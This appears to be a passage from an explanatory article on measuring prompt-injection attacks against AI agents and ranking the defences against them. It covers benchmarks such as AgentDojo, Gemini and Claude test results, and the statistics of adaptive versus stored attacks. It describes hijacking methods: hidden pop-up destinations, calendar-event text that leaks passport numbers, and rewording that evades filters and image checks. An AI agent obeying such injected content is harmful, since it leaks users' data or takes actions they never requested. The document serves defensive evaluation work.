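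These results are encouraging, but they come from the defences' own developers. A low PISmith score could also mean that the attacker never received a useful reward, as happened in the RAISED tests. This is less likely for SecPO, because three different attacks gave similar results and SecPO's training used none of them. Outsiders haven't yet had much time to design attacks for these particular defences, and earlier defences for image classifiers often failed once outsiders did so.

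GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. On harder tests, which used GPT-Red's strongest attacks and kinds of task left out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

The 12 retests also omitted an important type of defence, "plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues skipped these because the attacks would have been guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that such defences suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce an agent's usefulness.

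Other protections outside the model have also held up well so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations by an attacker that evolved its strategies over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code that checked each response before the user received it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Secrets are probably an easy case, because code can search for a known string but can't so easily recognise a harmful action. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty (2026) tested fixed rules enforced outside the model and concluded that the result is consistent with such rules being harder for an adaptive attacker to beat, but doesn't establish it.

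## Attacks on AI agents: reused, or refined for each target

Attacks refined on a particular defence usually succeed far more often than stored ones, as the 12 retests showed. This gap matters less to someone who only wants to know which of several agents is safest. Testing with stored attacks takes less work, and it would be enough for that purpose if it ranked the agents correctly, even if every measured success rate were too low.

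Several experiments have run both reused and refined attacks on the same targets, so the rankings from each can be compared. Because most of them tested one model with different defences added, their results are more useful for choosing a defence than for choosing a model.

### How attackers hijack an agent

When a user asks an agent to summarize new emails, the model calls the email tool, and the software adds the text of the emails to the same input that holds the user's request. The model cannot reliably tell the two apart, so a passage in an email that looks like an instruction can change what the model does next.

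Researchers at ETH Zurich created AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues used for eight of their 12 defences. It simulates attacks on AI agents in four environments: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. The attacker's goal in each test case, such as sending a link to a colleague, is called an injection task.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used AgentDojo to test the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that this version resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. With the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI then developed new attacks on the model using some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest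 new one succeeded 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

The change in the rate is large, but CAISI developed the new attacks for a single model, so the result can't show whether the ranking of the two versions would change.

CAISI also repeated attacks on five injection tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success on every task, the average would have passed 80% after two attempts, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

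### Stored and adaptive attacks on nine configurations

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026) has the most detailed comparison on AgentDojo. The team tested two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, without a defence and with each of eight defences. One of the eight is the team's own, RETA, which trains the model to check before each action whether the action follows from the user's task.

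Five stored attack templates ran on 420 cases. Six adaptive attacks, whose text was revised in response to the agent's behaviour, ran on 40 cases per model. The table gives success rates in per cent for Qwen3-4B, first averaged over the attacks and then for the strongest attack of each kind.

| Defence | Stored, average | Adaptive, average | Stored, highest | Adaptive, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
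| None | 33.3 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 57.5 |
| Spotlighting | 29.1 | 28.3 | 45.7 | 52.5 |
| Data Sentinel | 23.4 | 27.9 | 33.6 | 50.0 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1 | 16.3 | 25.5 | 27.5 |
| PromptGuard | 10.3 | 27.9 | 31.2 | 57.5 |
| MELON | 3.9 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 30.0 |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 25.0 |
| PIGuard | 3.3 | 33.8 | 5.7 | 50.0 |
| RETA | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 7.5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is

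ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of targets and d is the difference between a target's places in the two orders. Tied targets share the average of their places, which changes the calculation slightly.

For Qwen3-4B, the correlation between stored and adaptive attacks is 0.47 for the averages and 0.83 for the strongest attacks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations are 0.28 and 0.14. With nine configurations, a correlation below about 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance, so only the 0.83 is good evidence that stored and adaptive attacks rank the configurations similarly.

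PIGuard causes much of the disagreement. On both models, the average attack success rate against it is the second lowest of the nine under stored attacks and the highest under adaptive ones. Without PIGuard, the correlation between the averages rises to 0.91 for Qwen and 0.64 for Llama, though this does not justify excluding it. The two defences that only change the prompt, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, have almost the same average under both kinds of attack. The two filters, which were trained on known injections, do much worse when the attacker can reword the text. Stored attacks may therefore be reasonable for comparing defences that work in similar ways but poor for comparing a filter with a prompt change.

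Success rates vary even among the stored templates. On Qwen, PromptGuard blocked two of them completely, but a third succeeded in 31% of cases.

The adaptive attacks also had unequal query limits. A genetic search could make up to 200 queries per case, while RL-Hammer and PISmith, which train an attacker model, had 80. The genetic search had or tied for the highest success rate against all 18 combinations of model and defence. PISmith reached only 12.5% against MetaSecAlign on Qwen, compared with 94.0% in tests by SecOPD's developers. The models and set-ups differ, but 80 queries are probably too few to train an attacker, so a low success rate from such a short run is weak evidence about the defence's strength.

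### Choosing cases that a target has already failed

The team chose the 40 cases because the undefended model had already failed them. They ran six simple attack templates on that model and, from each environment, took ten cases where at least one template had worked, preferring those where the agent had also finished the user's task. This is a sensible way to save computing time, since a case that nobody can break is of little use for testing a defence. But the resulting rates apply to cases selected for being vulnerable, not to all cases.

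The table's stored and adaptive attacks were run on different sets of cases. An adaptive rate of 30% on 40 vulnerable cases could mean a much lower rate on all 420. To isolate the effect of adaptation, a tester would have to run the stored templates on the same 40 cases.

The adaptive attacks also fell well short of the best possible ones. At least one of the six simple templates had worked on each of the 40 selected cases. Because the models ran at temperature zero, trying all six again on the undefended Qwen should succeed every time, but the genetic search succeeded on only 57.5% of the cases.

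The team picked a new set of cases for each model, so the undefended averages of 32.1% for Qwen and 14.2% for Llama don't come from the same test. Testing both models on the cases that one of them failed would have been worse. Suppose models A and B each fail 20 of 100 cases, with five failures in common. If both are then tested on only the 20 cases A failed, A fails 100% and B fails 25%, although the two are equally vulnerable. The same thing happens whenever a benchmark collects attacks that beat an older model and then uses them to compare that model with a new one.

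With 40 cases, chance can also have a large effect on the measured rate. Each case changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points, and an observed rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

### Web pages that hide where a button leads

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) separates three conditions that other studies often merge: attacks borrowed from an older benchmark, new attacks that stay fixed, and new attacks refined against each defence.

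The researchers built pop-ups that look like ordinary notices, such as a message that the user's session has expired. The button leads to the attacker's sign-in page, a page that asks for permissions, or a file download, but a screenshot doesn't show the destination's address. They combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three destinations into 180 pages and ran each three times. An attack succeeded if the agent typed into the sign-in form, granted the permission or requested the file before the defence raised an alarm.

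In the refined condition, a language model rewrote the pop-up and chose the background after reading the defence's feedback. The model had ten tries per page, including the original. The selected page then ran three more times, and only those new runs counted. This is good practice because a page that succeeded once by luck would otherwise inflate the success rate.

The table gives success rates in per cent for a browser agent, which receives a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields. The rows are six of the 12 configurations.

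| Defence | Borrowed pop-ups | New fixed pages | Refined pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 89.3 | – |
| Image classifier | 35.1 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| Safe examples in the prompt | 36.3 | 90.9 | 95.2 |
| WARD-2B (trained detector) | 0.0 | 87.0 | 92.0 |
| DeAction (checks each action) | 0.0 | 70.4 | 74.1 |
| SnapGuard (checks the screenshot) | 0.0 | 15.9 | 80.6 |

The borrowed pop-ups come from VPI-Bench, and their text openly states the malicious task. Three of the five defences in the table stop them completely, so the borrowed test can't distinguish these three. WARD-2B then fails almost completely against the new fixed pages, before any refinement. It was weak against a different attack design, and a tester who had thought of that design could have found the weakness with a fixed set of pages. For SnapGuard, by contrast, most of the increase comes from refinement. Nearly all its alarms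 came from a check on image complexity, and plain borders around the screenshots had pushed most pages below the threshold. An attacker who could choose another background could easily avoid the check.

The borrowed rates depend partly on how capable the agent was. The undefended agent tried to follow the injected instruction in 98.8% of runs but completed the attack in only 35.1%. Two of the three kinds of attack required it to delete or edit a file in Google Drive, which it almost never managed. A more capable agent might look far more vulnerable on the same pages.

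Across all 11 defences for the browser agent, the ranking under refined pages correlates at 0.57 with the ranking under the borrowed pop-ups and at 0.70 with the ranking under the new fixed pages. For a second agent, which sees only screenshots, the rankings under fixed and refined pages correlate at 0.94 across ten defences. The rankings therefore agree fairly well here, but many defences are within a few points of each other, so their exact ranks mean little.

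The overall order of the defences was similar on the fixed and refined pages, but the best defence changed. SnapGuard was first by a wide margin for both agents on the fixed pages. On the refined pages, DeAction came first for the browser agent, and SnapGuard fell behind the safe examples for the other agent. However, DeAction raised a false alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

### Transferring successful pages to other agents

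Zhang and colleagues refined every page against agents running on Qwen3-VL-8B. They then tested the pages that had worked in at least two of the three final runs, without changing them, against agents running on two other models.

| Agent | Qwen3-VL-8B (source) | Gemma 4 12B | Muse Glimmer 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser agent | 96.6 | 84.1 | 94.7 |
| Screenshot-only agent | 98.3 | 92.2 | 83.9 |

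Pages refined on one model often work on another, as these averages (in per cent, over all defences) show. An attacker who can't query the real target could refine pages on a different agent protected by the same defence.

These rates are a poor basis for ranking the three models. The test included only pages that had succeeded against Qwen, so Qwen's rate could hardly be low. No pages were refined for the other two models, and which of them has the higher rate depends on the kind of agent. Muse's lower rate on the screenshot-only agent comes mainly from one pop-up offering a browser extension, where Muse usually pressed a key instead of clicking the button.

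Because of this selection, the transfer rates also don't show how many pages failed at the start. With DeAction on the browser agent, 134 of the 180 pages qualified, and 87.1% of attempts with them succeeded on Gemma. The rate for all 180 pages could be anywhere from 65%, if none of the other 46 would have worked on Gemma, to 90%, if all of them would have. Each defence also had its own selection of pages, so the transfer rates can't be used to rank the defences fairly.

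### Gemini with and without the defence in the loop

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind examined whether attacks developed on an undefended model are enough to adequately test a defence. The target was an agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. A shared calendar event contained the attacker's text, and the attack succeeded if the agent copied the user's passport number into the event.

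The attacker didn't know the number or the earlier conversation, so the same text had to work on many users. The team developed each text on one set of invented conversations and tested it on others, using TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search. In Actor-Critic, one model writes the text and another suggests improvements based on how probable the malicious action has become. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that make the action more likely.

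The table gives the highest success rate of any method, in per cent.

| Defence | Developed without the defence | Developed with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter (blocks improbable text) | 99.8 | 75.0 |
| Paraphrasing the retrieved text | 77.4 | 95.2 |
| Spotlighting | 75.2 | 82.4 |
| Classifier that reads the retrieved text | 68.2 | 14.8 |
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6 | 98.4 |
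| Self-reflection by the same model | 44.2 | 66.2 |
| Warning after the retrieved text | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Classifier that reads only the user's request and the response | 0.4 | 3.0 |

The rank correlation for these eight defences is 0.64, but it varies heavily with the attack, from 0.91 for Beam Search alone to 0.74 for TAP and 0.19 for Actor-Critic. The same two defences are the two safest in both columns. The attacks may have predicted the best defences so well because the team had developed them on the same model for the same task, which made them much closer to the target than a published template would be.

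Adaptation sometimes made the attack weaker. In eight of the 24 combinations of method and defence, the attack developed with the defence did worse than the one developed without it. With Actor-Critic, success against the classifier that reads the retrieved text fell from 68.2% without adaptation to 5.0% with it. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defence disrupted the feedback that guided the search, much as useless gradients had misled attackers on image classifiers. The defended model was still vulnerable to the unadapted attack, so a tester should run both and keep the higher rate. By that measure, the success rate against this classifier is at least 68.2%, but an adaptive test alone would have made the classifier look nearly as strong as the warning.

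In the same study, old attacks made Gemini 2.5 look more secure than it was. Google had trained the model partly on attacks that worked against Gemini 2.0. A set of 1,799 stored prompts, all built around attacks optimised on the older model, succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. When the team used TAP to generate new attacks for each model, the rates were 100% and 94.6% in the calendar scenario, and 99.8% and 53.6% in the email scenario. Gemini 2.5 was therefore more resistant than Gemini 2.0 in both scenarios, but the improvement was much larger for email.

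Gemini 2.5 did better in both kinds of test. But with only two models, two unrelated tests would agree on the order half the time, so a rank correlation would mean nothing. The size of the gap is more informative, and the stored prompts greatly overstated the gap in the calendar scenario. The comparison is inexact because the stored set involved five other tools and more kinds of private data.

### Success by number of attempts

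Some developers now publish attack success rates for several numbers of attempts, so readers can check whether the ranking of targets stays the same as attackers make more attempts. These figures are easy to attribute to the wrong test. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. But the model's system card, in which Anthropic describes its safety tests, reports success rates for coding of 0.3% with one attempt and 10.0% with 200.

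The three higher figures come from the security company Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* indicates. ART tests how agents use tools. It contains stored attacks that people wrote in a public competition. Gray Swan chose the ones that had worked on several models.

If every goal had the same 4.7% chance on each independent attempt, the repeated-attempt formula would give about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The published rate for ten attempts is close to this, but the rate for 100 is far lower, probably because the goals differ in difficulty. For example, if 37% of them could never succeed and each attempt on the rest had a 7.5% chance, the expected rates for one, ten and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, which almost exactly match the published rates. Other mixtures would also fit. Dependence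 between attempts might fit too, for instance if many stored attacks use the same idea.

The coding figures come from Shade, another Gray Swan product, which adapts its attacks to the target. The table gives Shade's success rates in per cent, without extra safeguards, for one attempt and then for 200.

| Model | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 0.3 → 10.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
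| Opus 4.5, standard thinking | 0.7 → 17.5 | 0.7 → 28.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 17.7 → 70.0 | 14.2 → 85.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5, standard thinking | 29.9 → 87.5 | 28.4 → 85.7 |

The four configurations rank in the same order at one attempt and at 200, apart from a tie. Four configurations of two related models are too few for a useful correlation, but Opus 4.5 is so far ahead of Sonnet 4.5 that their order is hardly in doubt.

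The computer-use test appears to include only 14 goals, since all its 200-attempt rates are multiples of one fourteenth. A model with a true failure rate of 19% would pass all 14 about one time in 20, so the zero for Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Sonnet's rate with extended thinking rose from 85.7% to 92.9% when Anthropic added safeguards, which would be a difference of one goal.

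Opus 4.6 shows why attack success rates can't be compared across releases without checking whether the attacks changed. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts. In computer use with extended thinking, they succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, compared with zero for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may be more vulnerable, but the attacks may also have been stronger, since Anthropic had announced that it would develop stronger ones after the existing ones had failed against Opus 4.5.

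By July 2026, published attack success rates were lower still. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. On a general Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Google's results with Kurakin and colleagues' agent swarm and OpenAI's results with GPT-Red are hard to compare with Anthropic's because the scenarios, the attackers and what counts as an attempt all differ.

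### One attacker and one budget for every developer

Tests that cover several developers' models avoid some of these differences. The Decoder reports attack success rates on ART as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and at most 63% for Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes joint work with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers on data from a public competition. A competition brings in new attacks, but participants may put more effort into attacking some models than others.

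Giving an adaptive attacker a fixed budget subjects every target to the same procedure and still allows attacks that suit each one, but it doesn't remove the advantage of being unfamiliar to the attacker. Any attacker starts with some information about what tends to work, from its training, stored examples or the people who built it. Shade, for example, combines search and reinforcement learning with insights from human testers.

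Suppose an attacker can try 1,000 strategies, of which ten work on model A and ten work on model B. Its developers built it using models like A, so at least one strategy that works on A is always among its first 50 attempts. The strategies that work on B are scattered at random through the 1,000. With a budget of 50 attempts, the attacker always beats A and beats B about 40% of the time. With 300 attempts, it beats B about 97% of the time. The two models have the same number of weaknesses, and B looks much safer at the smaller budget only because the attacker tries strategies in an order that suits A.

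Gray Swan's choice of attacks for ART could have a similar effect. An attack that worked on several models in the competition will probably work on models that resemble them, but a model with different training may resist it without being safer against new attacks. This could partly explain the lower rates for Anthropic's models, though it probably doesn't explain all of the difference of about 29 points.

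The same number of attempts can also yield more information against one defence than another. In the web-agent tests, SnapGuard returned its measured values and DeAction returned its full response, while a defence that only changed the prompt returned nothing beyond the agent's behaviour. A search could therefore get more information from each attempt against SnapGuard.

The attack success rate also depends on the denominator. Anthropic gives its own browser attacker 100 attempts per environment and calculates the rate over the attacks that each model encounters. A less capable agent may encounter fewer attacks because it gets lost before it reaches the malicious page. If it fell for six of 40 attacks, its rate would be 15%, higher than the 10% for an agent that fell for ten of 100, even though it was hijacked fewer times.

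A tester can use a crossover experiment to measure how much a model benefits from being unfamiliar to the attacker. One copy of the attacker trains on model A and another on model B, with equal budgets, and each copy then attacks both models. If A is more vulnerable to both copies, the attacker's training doesn't explain the difference. If each copy does better on the model it trained on, the ranking depends on which model the attacker trained on, which a test with a single shared attacker would not have revealed.
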